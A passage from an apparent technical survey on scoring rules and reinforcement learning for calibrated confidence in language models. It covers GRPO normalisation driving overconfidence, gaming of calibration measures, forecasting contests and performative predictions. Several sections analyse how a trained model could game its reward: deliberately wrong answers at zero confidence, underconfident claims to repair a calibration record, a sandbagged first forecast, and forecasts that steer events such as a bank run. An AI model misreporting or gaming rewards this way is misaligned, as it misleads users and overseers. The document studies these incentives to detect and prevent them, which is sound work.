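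Loss aversion, giving losses more weight than equal gains, also makes reports less informative. Suppose a forecaster who reports probability q earns 0.25 − (q − a)², where a is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a report of 50% always earns 0. If the forecaster counts negative rewards double, the best report is exactly 50% for any belief between one third and two thirds. A designer who doubles negative rewards to discourage bad mistakes creates the same incentive in training.

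### Correcting people's reports

People paid by the Brier score might misreport their beliefs because of their attitude to risk or because of probability weighting, which means treating a 90% chance as if it were, say, 80%. *Is the Quadratic Scoring Rule really incentive compatible?* (Sonnemans and Offerman, 2001) identified both reasons and proposed a way to correct the reports for them. *A Truth Serum for Non-Bayesians* (Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues, 2009) extended the approach to theories in which people don't maximise expected utility.

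Offerman and colleagues first record what each person reports for events with known probabilities, such as dice rolls. They then use that record to infer the person's beliefs about other events from their reports. They gave participants the example of a statement that snow fell in Amsterdam in March 1861. If someone reports 83% for events with a known chance of 90%, the correction changes a report of 83% for the snow to 90%. The researchers don't need to know why the person misreports, but they need a separate record for each person, which takes a lot of work.

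*Lossed in translation* (Offerman and Palley, 2015) presents a ready-made method for recovering the beliefs of loss-averse people. The method can't rely on inferring beliefs from reports made under the ordinary scoring rule, because many beliefs may lead to the same middling report.

The other approach is to change the payment. *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (Hossain and Okui, 2013) replaces the varying payment with a lottery between two fixed prizes. Applied to the Brier score, the rule draws a random number between 0 and 1 and awards the larger prize if (q − a)² is below it. The chance of winning the larger prize is therefore 1 − (q − a)², and a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.9 and reports it honestly wins 91% of the time. Because only two payments are possible, anyone who prefers the larger one should maximise the chance of winning it, whatever the shape of U. Sandroni and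 Shmaya describe the same principle for proper scores in general. In Hossain and Okui's experiments, people's reports were closer to the true probabilities under the lottery than under the ordinary Brier score.

But people don't necessarily respond to the lottery as the theory predicts. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, found that participants misreported more when they were told about the incentives. Their reports leaned towards the centre, the direction of error that the lottery was designed to prevent. When participants chose directly among the payment options, most did not choose the one that is best in theory. An earlier version, *Belief Elicitation* (2020), reported error rates above 40% with full information, and only 15% of participants consistently told the truth. Truthful reports were most common when the researchers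 withheld the numerical details of the incentives. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* confirmed the bias towards the centre, but it reanalysed the original data and so doesn't add independent evidence.

### Where a model's risk attitude could come from

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average reward. An increase of 0.1 counts the same whether it lifts a reward from 0 to 0.1 or from 0.9 to 1, so the training objective is risk-neutral unless the program transforms the rewards. This holds even if the model doesn't value the reward or receive it as input.

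The lottery is therefore unnecessary in training, and it adds noise. When an answer is correct, confidences of 90% and 80% earn 0.99 and 0.96, a difference of 0.03 every time. Under the lottery, both would usually earn 1, and the average difference would reach twice its standard error only after more than 200 draws of each. The lottery would help only if a later step applied a curved function to each reward separately. Such a function can change which report is best, but not when the reward has only two possible values.

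The correction used by Offerman and colleagues transfers better to language models. A designer can compare a model's stated confidences with the share of correct answers on held-out questions, then use the comparison to adjust later confidences. Thousands of labelled answers replace the dice used in the original experiments. As with people, the correction can't distinguish different beliefs that the model reports as the same number.

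A trained model may still change its reports when a prompt mentions stakes. It could have picked up cautious phrasing from human texts about medicine or money, or from earlier training that rewarded careful replies. In the experiments with stated penalties for error, the models often responded more to the wording than to the numbers. A risk-neutral training objective doesn't rule out such behaviour, because the stakes in a prompt are just part of the text, and if the training prompts don't mention stakes, the reward doesn't depend on how the model responds to them.

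A designer can describe stakes in some training prompts while leaving the reward unchanged. If the model then lowers its stated confidence from 90% to 80% because a mistake would be serious, it loses 0.01 of expected Brier reward, just as it would without the stakes. The stakes should affect only what a person or program does with the model's stated confidence.

### Clipping, scaling and penalties for change

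Adding the same constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, leaves the best report unchanged. Using a different multiplier for each outcome does change it. If the program multiplies the score by w₁ when the claim is true and by w₀ when it is false, the best report under any strictly proper score has odds of

p/(1 − p) × w₁/w₀.

If a model is 90% confident in a claim, doubling the Brier penalty for false claims lowers its best report from 90% to 82%, which halves the reported odds from 9 to 4.5.

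Clipping can be much worse. Suppose a program raises every Brier reward below −0.5 to −0.5, to keep extreme values out of the update. A false claim then gets the same reward at 71% confidence as at 100%. If the model's belief is 0.6, reporting 100% gives an average reward of 0.4 × (−0.5) = −0.20, while honestly reporting 60% gives −0.24. The best report is 100% for every belief above 0.5. For any c between 0.5 and 1, clipping rewards at −c makes 100% the best report whenever the belief is above c.

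Clipping the confidence before computing a logarithmic score is safer, provided the program limits it at both ends. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a floor under the probability given to the actual outcome, without a matching ceiling, makes the score slightly improper. With a floor of 0.001, a model that believes an outcome is 99.95% likely scores about 0.0005 higher in expectation by reporting 100% than by reporting its true belief.

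Many training programs also subtract a KL penalty from the reward when the model departs from the original model. Suppose the original model writes "90%" ten times as often as "70%" for claims with a 0.7 chance of being true. The honest report of 70% earns 0.04 more on average under the Brier score. If the penalty has weight β, the optimal trained model's ratio is ten divided by e^(0.04/β). With β = 0.04, it would still write "90%" 3.7 times as often as "70%", but with β = 0.001 it would almost never write "90%". The penalty does little harm only if it is small relative to differences in the score, which are often tiny.

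### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and then divides by the group's standard deviation. Bereket and Leskovec, as well as Ye and colleagues, show that subtracting the mean multiplies the average update by 1 − 1/K, where K is the number of responses in the group, and leaves its direction unchanged. Dividing by the standard deviation can change the direction of the average update.

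Suppose the model samples several probabilities for the same event, all close to q, and the program scores them against the one outcome. If the event happens, a report that is higher by a small amount d earns about 2(1 − q)d more Brier reward. If it doesn't happen, the same report earns about 2qd less. The average gain from the higher report is

2d[p(1 − q) − (1 − p)q] = 2d(p − q),

which is zero at q = p. Honest reporting is stable because the less likely outcome, though rarer, has a larger effect on the reward. If q = p = 0.9, a miss moves the reward nine times as much as a hit, but hits are nine times as common.

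Let s be the standard deviation of the reports in the group. The rewards then have a standard deviation of about 2(1 − q)s if the event happens and 2qs if it doesn't. After the division, the higher report gains d/s from one outcome and loses d/s from the other, so its average advantage is

p(d/s) − (1 − p)(d/s) = (2p − 1)d/s.

The update no longer depends on the current report q. Each update favours higher reports whenever p is above one half, so reports drift to 100%, and they drift to 0% whenever p is below one half.

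A group of two shows the effect exactly. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that the division then keeps only the sign of the difference between the two rewards. Suppose the event has a 60% chance and the two reports are 60% and 70%.

| Outcome | Rewards for 60% / 70% | Advantage of 70%, mean subtracted | Advantage of 70%, also divided |
|---|---|---|---|
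| Event happens | −0.16 / −0.09 | +0.035 | +1 |
| Event doesn't happen | −0.36 / −0.49 | −0.065 | −1 |
| Average at p = 0.6 | −0.24 / −0.25 | −0.005 | +0.2 |

The undivided update correctly discourages 70%, but the divided one encourages it. A comparison of 80% with 90% would give the same +0.2.

The result agrees with Bereket and Leskovec's formula for large groups, in which GRPO divides each outcome's contribution to the advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards under that outcome. Substituting the approximate standard deviations for clustered reports gives the factor 2p − 1. The same factor appears for the logarithmic score and any other smooth, strictly proper score, because the slope of the score cancels in the same way. In effect, dividing by the standard deviation turns a proper score into an absolute-difference penalty like DCPO's. Such a penalty favours reporting the median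 outcome, which is 0 or 1 unless p is exactly one half.

The weights also show why the error grows during training. When the reports cluster around q, the update moves them towards a target whose odds are the true odds times the odds of q. If the true chance is 0.7 and the reports cluster at 70%, the target is 84%. Once the reports reach 84%, the target rises to 93%. Early in training, when the reports are spread evenly over the scale, both outcomes give the same standard deviation, so dividing by it causes little error.

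This drift requires the responses in a group to share an outcome that the model can't predict with certainty. Forecasts of the same event always share an outcome, and answers to a factual question share one when they are all the same. If a model can't tell a set of questions apart, and its answers are all right for 70% of the questions and all wrong for the rest, the division pushes its confidence on every question in the set towards 100%. When a group contains both right and wrong answers, its responses don't share an outcome and the calculation is more complicated.

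The problem is easy to miss in work on mathematics, where a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that, with these rewards, GRPO maximises a function that rises with the chance of a correct answer. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards changes how much weight each question gets, but not which answer to a question is best.

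With more than two outcomes, the division needn't lead to overconfidence. Ye and colleagues show that the new target comes from dividing each outcome's probability by the standard deviation of the rewards under that outcome (plus GRPO's small constant), then rescaling the results to add up to 1. Suppose the true chances are 50%, 30% and 20%, and the standard deviations are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The target becomes 33%, 40% and 27%, which makes the second outcome the most likely instead of the first.

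### Experiments with and without the division

Bereket and Leskovec first tested the effect on 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories. Each category had a hidden rate of "yes" answers, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Their minimal "language model" chose one of 99 probabilities, from 0.01 to 0.99, and was rewarded with the logarithmic score. With standard GRPO, it came to report 0.99 for every category with a rate above one half and 0.01 for every category with a rate below. This matches the derivation, including the size of the error. The rates above one half average about 0.75, so reports of 0.99 should give an ECE of about 0.24.

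They then trained Qwen3-4B on data from a large gene-perturbation experiment. For each gene, the model estimated the chance that reducing the gene's activity would strongly affect a given pattern of activity in the cell. They tested it on genes that were not perturbed in the training data.

| Task | GRPO version | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial questions | With division | 0.239 | 0.75 | 75% |
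| Artificial questions | Without division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 75% |
| Gene experiments | With division | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| Gene experiments | Without division | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |

Accuracy hardly changes because here it measures whether a report is on the correct side of 50%. The AUROC falls because the extreme reports no longer distinguish a 60% chance from a 90% one. Models trained with PPO or REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, which compares each reward with the mean of the others in the group, were about as well calibrated as those trained with GRPO without the division. GRPO's clipping of large updates caused no noticeable bias, even at a very strict setting.

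Bereket and Leskovec trained only with the logarithmic score and analyzed the Brier score theoretically. Ye and colleagues tested both scores on a much larger model, the 106-billion-parameter GLM-4.5-Air, which searched news articles before forecasting events from Polymarket. They trained it in groups of 16 responses, with and without the division. Under either reward, the division made both scores progressively worse during training, while the accuracy of the top choice stayed about the same. Most of the damage was to calibration, and the forecasts became too extreme. The derivation assumes that all responses use the same evidence, but here the model searched separately for each response, so the problem also occurs when that assumption doesn't hold.

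In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) left out both the division and the KL penalty to preserve the score's incentives. They trained GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 yes/no questions from the news, changing only the scoring rule between runs, and tested it on 965 others.

| Reward | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
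| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(8,8), concentrated near 0.5 | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

All four rewards improved calibration, though the last one only slightly. It gives nearly the same reward for 90% as for 99%, so the model has little incentive to be accurate near 0% and 100%. The differences between the logarithmic and Brier versions are small, and the table shows only one training run per score. Turtel and colleagues didn't train a version with the division, so their results show only that a model can become well calibrated without it.

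There seems to be little reason to keep the division. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* found that it also shifts the outcome of training with a reward for diverse answers, by an amount that rises and falls irregularly with group size. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing the division improved both quality and diversity when a learned model supplied noisy rewards, but made little difference when rewards were sparse and reliable. Dr. GRPO, the variant that Turtel and colleagues used, leaves the division out. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies this as the essential difference from GRPO for right-or-wrong rewards. A designer who needs to control the size of the updates can divide all rewards by a fixed number.

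Single outcomes remain noisy even without the division. Singh and colleagues reduced this noise by using win rates as targets for their football forecasts. Win rates should also limit the harm from the division, because if the targets for comparable situations all lie near 0.7, their median does too.

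## Repeated questions, contests and predictions that change outcomes

A proper score makes honesty the best choice for a single report. The guarantee extends to many reports if the training program adds up their scores and each report affects only its own score. Designers often break this condition, for example by rewarding a model's calibration over a whole record, keeping only the best of several forecasts, giving more influence to forecasters with good histories, or publishing a forecast that people act on. A forecaster can then accept a slightly lower score on one report to earn more elsewhere.

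### Repairing a calibration record

Suppose a model has made twenty claims at 70% confidence and only ten were true. Even an honest model would get ten or fewer right about 5% of the time. If the designer rewards calibration over the whole record and the model has access to its past results, it can bring the record back to about 70% by stating 70% confidence in fourteen more claims that are nearly certain to be true. If all fourteen are true, the record shows 24 true claims out of 34, or 70.6%.

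This repair lowers the total Brier score by about 1.26, because each of the fourteen near-certain claims earns about −0.09 instead of 0. It also harms users, who see reliable claims marked as doubtful.

*Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a forecaster can always cancel out chance miscalibration by misreporting a later forecast. Events come in threes: a fair coin landing heads, something that certainly won't happen, and something that certainly will. An honest forecaster says 50%, 0% and 100%. A strategic forecaster says the same, except that it gives 50% for the impossible event after heads and for the certain event after tails. Exactly half of its 50% forecasts then come true. Over 300 forecasts, the honest forecaster has an average ECE of about 0.013 because the coin flips vary by chance, while the strategic one has an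 ECE of zero. But the strategic forecaster's average Brier penalty is 0.167, twice the honest one's 0.083.

Haghtalab and colleagues found large incentives of this kind in almost every existing calibration measure. They propose computing a smoothed calibration error on random subsets of the forecasts and averaging the results. A misreport then often falls in a different subset from the error it was meant to offset. Under this measure, an honest forecaster's expected penalty is at most a constant multiple of the lowest achievable one.

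When outcomes arrive between forecasts, no measure that reliably separates calibrated from miscalibrated forecasts can completely remove the incentive to misreport, as Gokul, Hu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*. In their simplest example, a forecaster gives the chance of heads on twenty coin flips, then forecasts twenty events that are certain to happen. If every flip comes up tails, a forecaster who keeps saying 50% for the certain events ends up with a perfect calibration record. The chance of twenty tails is only about one in a million, and the remaining incentive can be similarly tiny. Gokul and colleagues get close to full truthfulness by subtracting an allowance for chance variation from the calibration error and adding a small Brier (squared-error) penalty. For forecasts scored together as a batch, *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration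 Measure* (2025) provides a measure that is fully truthful.

A language model trained on separate questions normally doesn't see how its other answers turned out, so it can't repair its calibration record in this way. An agent can do so if it forecasts a series of events and sees results between forecasts. The simplest protection is to reward each claim with a proper score and use ECE only for evaluation.

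### Calibration without knowledge

A forecaster can become calibrated without knowing anything about the subject. Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster who can randomize forecasts can get arbitrarily close to calibration on any sequence of events. A fixed rule can't do this, because if it rained whenever the rule gave less than 50% and stayed dry otherwise, every forecast would be off by at least 50 percentage points.

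*Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) explains the result as a game between a forecaster and a "rainmaker". A forecaster who knew the rainmaker's strategy, including the probabilities of any random choices in it, could announce the true chance of rain each day and would be calibrated in the long run. The forecaster therefore has a good reply to every rainmaker strategy. The minimax theorem for finite two-player games then implies that a single randomized forecasting strategy does well against all of them.

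The proof also shows how long this takes. The forecaster rounds each forecast to one of N evenly spaced values, which adds an error of at most 1/(2N). Over T days, chance variation adds at most ½√(N/T) on average. With T = N³, the two errors add up to at most 1/N, so 1,000 days are enough for an expected calibration error of at most 0.1. According to Hart, several journals rejected Foster and Vohra's paper because they thought the result could not be true.

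Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, describe the general technique as choosing each forecast so that the expected track record can only improve. Foster and Hart (2023) compare two forecasters in a place where it rains every other day. One correctly alternates between 100% and 0%, and the other always says 50%. Both are perfectly calibrated and would receive the same reward for calibration alone, but their Brier penalties are 0 and 0.25, respectively.

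### Rewards that compare answers across questions

Discrimination, unlike calibration, requires knowing which answers are correct. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez and Rohrbach, 2026) rewards discrimination by comparing a model's answers to different questions. Its method, CARE, is meant for systems that keep confident answers and pass the rest to a person or a stronger model. The main measure is coverage at a given risk, which is the largest share of answers a system can accept, starting from the most confident, while keeping the error rate among them below a limit such as 5%.

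During training, CARE pools 384 or 512 answers to several questions and finds the confidence threshold τ that gives the highest coverage at each of seven error limits. An answer with label a and confidence q earns

(2a − 1) · sign(q − τ) · (q − τ)²

at each threshold. If τ is 0.5, a correct answer earns 0.04 at 70% confidence and −0.04 at 30%. Two further rewards encourage the model to use many different numbers, and the total also includes rewards for correctness, format and the Brier score.

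Rodriguez and Rohrbach trained Qwen2.5-7B and compared it with RLCR. Before measuring ECE, they recalibrated the confidences using 1,000 training questions for mathematics or 500 for HotpotQA.

| Training questions | Test questions | Coverage at 5% error, RLCR / CARE | AUROC, RLCR / CARE | ECE, RLCR / CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 0.8% / 42.4% | 0.678 / 0.837 | 0.087 / 0.125 |
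| Mathematics | Other subjects | 4.9% / 15.9% | 0.615 / 0.673 | 0.257 / 0.221 |
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 34.7% / 74.7% | 0.788 / 0.807 | 0.019 / 0.080 |
| HotpotQA | Other subjects | 12.3% / 23.6% | 0.677 / 0.714 | 0.274 / 0.274 |

Accuracy stayed within three points of RLCR's in all four comparisons. Part of the gain in coverage comes from more finely graded confidence values. The RLCR model mostly used round values such as 80% and 90%, and a program must accept or reject all answers with the same confidence as a group. If more than 5% of the answers in the top group are wrong, coverage at 5% error is close to zero even when the model ranks its answers fairly well. Training with the rewards for varied numbers but without the coverage rewards already gave 16.3% coverage on mathematics. The benefit varies by model. For the smaller Gemma 4 E2B, coverage at 5% error rose only from 0% to 0.7%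 on mathematics, though it reached 58.2% on HotpotQA.

Over many questions, the Brier score is best on average when the reported confidence q equals the probability p that the answer is right. Rodriguez and Rohrbach argue that scoring each answer separately pushes confidences to 0 or 1, but that is true only of a single label. The coverage reward does favour extremes. With the threshold τ fixed, its average is (2p − 1) times a quantity that rises with q, so on its own it is highest at 100% confidence whenever p is above one half. Adding an equally weighted Brier reward limits the distortion. If every threshold were 0.9, the best confidence to report for an answer with a 0.7 chance of being right would be about 76%. CARE therefore suits a system that only needs to rank answers, while a system that shows probabilities to users needs something closer to a proper score.

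The coverage reward also brings back the incentive to answer wrongly on purpose, because a wrong answer at 0% confidence earns τ² and a correct one loses τ². Rodriguez and Rohrbach warn that raising its weight carelessly can teach the model to give terrible answers with zero confidence. Their weights avoid this, since a correct answer at 0% confidence still earns at least 0.2 more in total than a wrong one.

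### When only the best forecast wins

Suppose an event has a 60% chance, ten rivals all forecast 60%, and only the best Brier score wins a prize. An eleventh forecaster who also says 60% ties with them and has a 9% chance of winning. A forecast of 61% wins outright whenever the event happens, which is 60% of the time, and worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.0001.

Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, modelled forecasters who care about their rank as well as their score. They found that a forecaster who wants to beat a rival should typically exaggerate towards 0 or 1. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give an example in which one forecaster believes an event is 80% likely and another believes it is 90% likely. If both report honestly, the first forecaster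 wins only if the event doesn't happen, which that forecaster considers 20% likely. If the first forecaster instead reports more than 90%, they win if the event happens, which they consider 80% likely.

People do respond to this incentive. The winner of Kaggle's 2017 contest to predict American college basketball results told the company that he had modelled his competitors' likely submissions as well as the games. He then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

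Witkowski and colleagues prove that no deterministic rule for choosing a winner can make honesty strictly better than every other report. Such a rule has only finitely many possible results, while a forecaster can choose among infinitely many probabilities, so some different reports must do equally well. Their solution is a lottery. With n forecasters and a proper score between 0 and 1, each forecaster wins with probability

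1/n + (own score − average score of the others)/n.

These probabilities add up to 1. A forecaster can't change the others' scores, so the best way to raise their own chance is to report honestly. *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (Kilgour and Gerchak, 2004) introduced the idea, using the same difference as a payment. Dividing each score by the total instead would distort the incentive, because the total depends on the outcome.

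However, the lottery barely favours the better forecaster. In the two-person example, if the true chance is 80%, the forecaster who says 80% wins 50.5% of the time. Witkowski and colleagues therefore also propose holding a separate lottery for each event and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. Over many independent events, this almost always selects the most accurate forecaster. Honesty is optimal here only if forecasters believe the events are independent.

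### Picking the best sample or checkpoint

A training program can create a contest between a model's own samples. Suppose it samples several forecasts of the same event, keeps the one with the best score and trains the model to imitate it. If the forecasts range from q − d to q + d and the event happens, the highest forecast wins. If it doesn't happen, the lowest wins. The average winner is

p(q + d) + (1 − p)(q − d) = q + (2p − 1)d.

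For any event that is more likely than not, the imitated forecast is therefore too high on average, even if q is already correct. With p = q = 0.7 and d = 0.1, the model moves towards 74%. Repeated rounds push it further towards 100%, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation has the same effect. Using every sample, weighted by its score relative to the group's mean, avoids this bias.

Choosing between checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different points in training) carries a smaller risk of the same kind. Suppose every test event has a 70% chance of happening, and one checkpoint predicts 70% while another predicts 80%. The overconfident checkpoint gets the better Brier score 24% of the time on 20 independent events, but less than 1% of the time on 500. Comparing more checkpoints makes it more likely that one wins by luck, so the designer should confirm the winner on fresh questions.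 The questions must also be reasonably independent, because a hundred questions about the same election may contain little more information than one.

### Reports that affect later influence

Some systems combine several forecasters and give more weight to those that have done well. A forecaster that wants influence therefore cares about its next weight rather than its score. In *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020) studied how to learn which forecasters to trust without giving them a reason to misreport.

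A common method multiplies a forecaster's weight by e^(−η × penalty), where η sets how fast weights change. Because this function of the score is curved, it has the same effect as a risk attitude. With η = 0.5 and the Brier penalty, a forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance should report about 75% to maximize their expected weight before the weights are rescaled to sum to 1.

*Incentive-compatible Bandits* (2024) explains that typical update rules have this problem and that updates linear in the penalty avoid it. For example, the program can multiply each weight by

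1 − η × (own penalty − weighted average penalty).

The new weights still add up to 1 without a further division, and the forecaster maximizes its expected weight by minimizing its expected penalty.

This honesty need not make the combined forecast much worse. Researchers measure the difference by regret, which is the system's total penalty minus that of the best single forecaster in hindsight. According to *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (2023), a truthful algorithm that receives all K forecasts in each of T rounds has regret of order √(T ln K), so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. If it receives only the forecast it chose, regret is of order T^(2/3)(K ln K)^(1/3), which grows faster with the number of rounds. In tests on forecasts from the news site FiveThirtyEight, Freeman and colleagues' algorithms had regret comparable to that of standard methods.

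These guarantees assume that forecasters care only about their weight in the next round. For forecasters who plan further ahead, Freeman and colleagues found a truthful algorithm whose regret shrank in practice, but they did not prove that it always does. Later work showed that one standard algorithm is approximately truthful for such forecasters, because any report further than about 1/√T from a forecaster's belief always does worse than some alternative.

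A single language model has a similar incentive if its report determines what happens next. Suppose the model gets another question, worth an average reward of 0.5, whenever it reports confidence below 80%. If its actual confidence is 85%, reporting 79% lowers its expected Brier reward by 0.0036 but gains it an average of 0.5 from the extra question. The incentive arises only if training credits the first report with the later reward. The designer can remove it by crediting each report only with its own score or by fixing the questions in advance.

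A model that revises its forecast over time can also have an incentive to misreport. If the reward is the sum of the scores at each date, the model does best by reporting honestly throughout. But suppose the designer rewards improvement, calculated as the first forecast's Brier penalty minus the last one's. The model then controls the baseline against which its improvement is measured. If it initially believes an event is 70% likely, it does best to start with a forecast of 0%, because this raises the expected first penalty from 0.21 to 0.70.

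### Forecasts that change the event

McCarthy's 1956 analysis of proper scores explicitly assumed that neither the forecaster nor the person paying could influence the event being forecast, as *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out. Forecasts that do influence the event are called performative. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) works out what proper scores reward for such forecasts.

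Let f(q) be the chance of the event after the forecaster publishes q. A forecast is honest if it is a fixed point, meaning that f(q) = q, so that it is still correct once people have reacted to it. Take a product launch that becomes slightly more likely to succeed when the forecast is high:

f(q) = 0.7 + 0.25(q − 0.7).

The only fixed point is 70%. Under the Brier score, the expected reward for reporting q is −(q − f(q))² − f(q)(1 − f(q)). The second term now depends on the report too.

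| Forecast | Resulting chance | Loss from misstatement | Loss from uncertainty | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.700 | 0 | 0.210 | −0.210 |
| 0.8 | 0.725 | 0.006 | 0.199 | −0.205 |
| 0.9 | 0.750 | 0.023 | 0.188 | −0.210 |

The best forecast is 80%, although the chance of success is then only 72.5%. The forecaster accepts a small error in exchange for a more predictable outcome. With G as the score's convex function, the best forecast, unless it is 0 or 1, satisfies

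q − f(q) = f′(q) × G′(q)/G″(q).

For the Brier score the last factor is q − ½, so the error grows with the forecast's influence and its distance from 50%. The logarithmic score has the same problem, and its best forecast in this example is about 77%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper score has cases where the only honest forecast isn't the best one. Under fairly mild assumptions about how f varies, an honest forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is almost never optimal.

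The incentive can also favour a harmful outcome. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be honest, because publishing any of them would make the chance of a run match the forecast. But with the function they use to relate the forecast to the chance of a run, the Brier score is highest when the AI forecasts a run with certainty. That forecast makes the chance of a run about 95%, compared with 10% if the AI had forecast 10%.

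These results assume an ideal forecaster that knows f and maximizes its expected score. Oesterheld and colleagues also ran simulations with simple, randomly generated functions and five possible outcomes, in which the average distance between the highest-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.10. They did not train language models, so the work shows that the incentive exists but not how readily a model would learn to follow it.

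### Removing the incentive to influence events

For yes/no events, a different score can make the error as small as the designer likes, provided the forecast's influence is bounded. Oesterheld and colleagues use a score with G′(q) = e^(Kq), so G′/G″ is always 1/K. To keep the error in the product example at 0.01, K must be 25. The score's curvature is then about 65 times as large at 2/3 as at 1/2, so a model trained with it would have little reason to be accurate near 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues also show that every score with such a guarantee has stakes that vary exponentially. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small.

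In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) finds a simple class of scores that removes the incentive for manipulation, but the model also includes audits.

The designer can also score only forecasts that nobody has read, an approach related to earlier proposals for AI systems that predict worlds they can't influence. This gives the model no incentive to steer events, but its forecasts then describe what happens when nobody reads them. If the product launch has a 60% chance without a published forecast, the model should forecast 60%, but publishing that figure would raise the chance to 67.5%.

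When a forecast affects the outcome by changing someone's decision, the designer can ask for a separate forecast for each possible decision. For example, the bank's AI could estimate the chance of a run with and without a government guarantee. But only the forecast for the chosen option can be checked, so the model may gain by steering the choice towards the option with the more predictable outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues cite a proposal to choose at random some of the time, which can restore the right incentives but is hard to justify when the decision matters.

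A more general remedy is to change how the model learns. The training program treats the observed outcomes as fixed, finds the forecast that fits them best, publishes it and repeats the process. The model therefore gets no credit for its forecast's effect on the event. In the product example, a first forecast of 90% leads to a 75% chance, so the next forecast is 75%. The next two are about 71% and 70%, which is the fixed point. Oesterheld and colleagues show that repeated gradient updates of this kind also lead to honest forecasts under suitable conditions. Which fixed point the model reaches depends on where it starts, so it could still settle on the 90% forecast of a bank run.

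Training on past events has a similar advantage, because a new forecast can't change an outcome that has already happened. The incentive to influence events returns if the designer publishes the model's forecasts and then uses reinforcement learning to reward each one based on the outcome it helped bring about.

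## Testing a trained model for these failures

A model can be well calibrated without its confidences being useful. If it is right on 77.5% of questions and states 77.5% every time, its ECE is zero, but its confidences don't help anyone decide which answers to check. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) uses such a model to argue that calibration is not enough. The paper adds that a model is calibrated only for a particular set of questions. If this model is right on 95% of the easy half and 60% of the hard half, its stated confidence is off by 17.5 points on each half.

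### Murphy's split of the Brier score

The meteorologist Murphy published a way to split the average Brier score into three parts in 1973, as *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) recounts. Group the answers by stated confidence. For each group, let w be its share of all answers, q its confidence and r the fraction that are right, and let r̄ be the fraction right overall. Then

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + base uncertainty, where

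calibration error = Σ w(q − r)²
discrimination = Σ w(r − r̄)²
base uncertainty = r̄(1 − r̄).

Base uncertainty is the score a constant reporter gets. The table shows the split for the earlier example of 100 questions, half with a 0.95 chance of a correct answer and half with a 0.6 chance.

| Model | ECE | Calibration error | Discrimination | Base uncertainty | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
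| Honest | 0 | 0 | 0.0306 | 0.1744 | 0.1438 | 0.75 |
| Constant reporter | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1744 | 0.1744 | 0.50 |
| Skips the harder half | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 | 0.50 |
| Overconfident (states 99% and 90%) | 0.17 | 0.0458 | 0.0306 | 0.1744 | 0.1896 | 0.75 |

The model that skips questions has by far the best Brier score, but only because its base uncertainty is low. The overconfident model has the worst score, but it ranks answers as well as the honest model does. A simple rescaling would correct its confidences, while no rescaling can help the model that always reports the same confidence.

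The discrimination term ignores direction, so a model that states 0% for every right answer and 100% for every wrong one gets the maximum discrimination score. Its AUROC of 0 would reveal the reversal. The split into calibration error and discrimination is also only approximate when a group contains different confidences. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), grouping stated confidences into ten bins left a discrepancy of 0.003 to 0.006. Grouping by the exact stated confidence avoids this, but very small groups inflate both calibration error and discrimination by chance.

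### The tests in order

The tester needs the trained model, the model it started from, and a second copy of that starting model, trained on the same data but rewarded only for correctness. All three should answer the same labelled questions that were not used in training. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) explains that comparing models question by question removes the variation that comes from question difficulty. The tester can estimate the margin of error by repeatedly resampling the questions, keeping all the answers to each question together.

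| Test | Failure it detects | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Accuracy by difficulty, against the twin | Deliberate errors | Accuracy matches on easy questions and drops on hard ones, with confidences near 0% |
| 2. Fixed questions with forced answers | Skipping hard questions | Calibration is good on voluntary answers and poor on forced ones |
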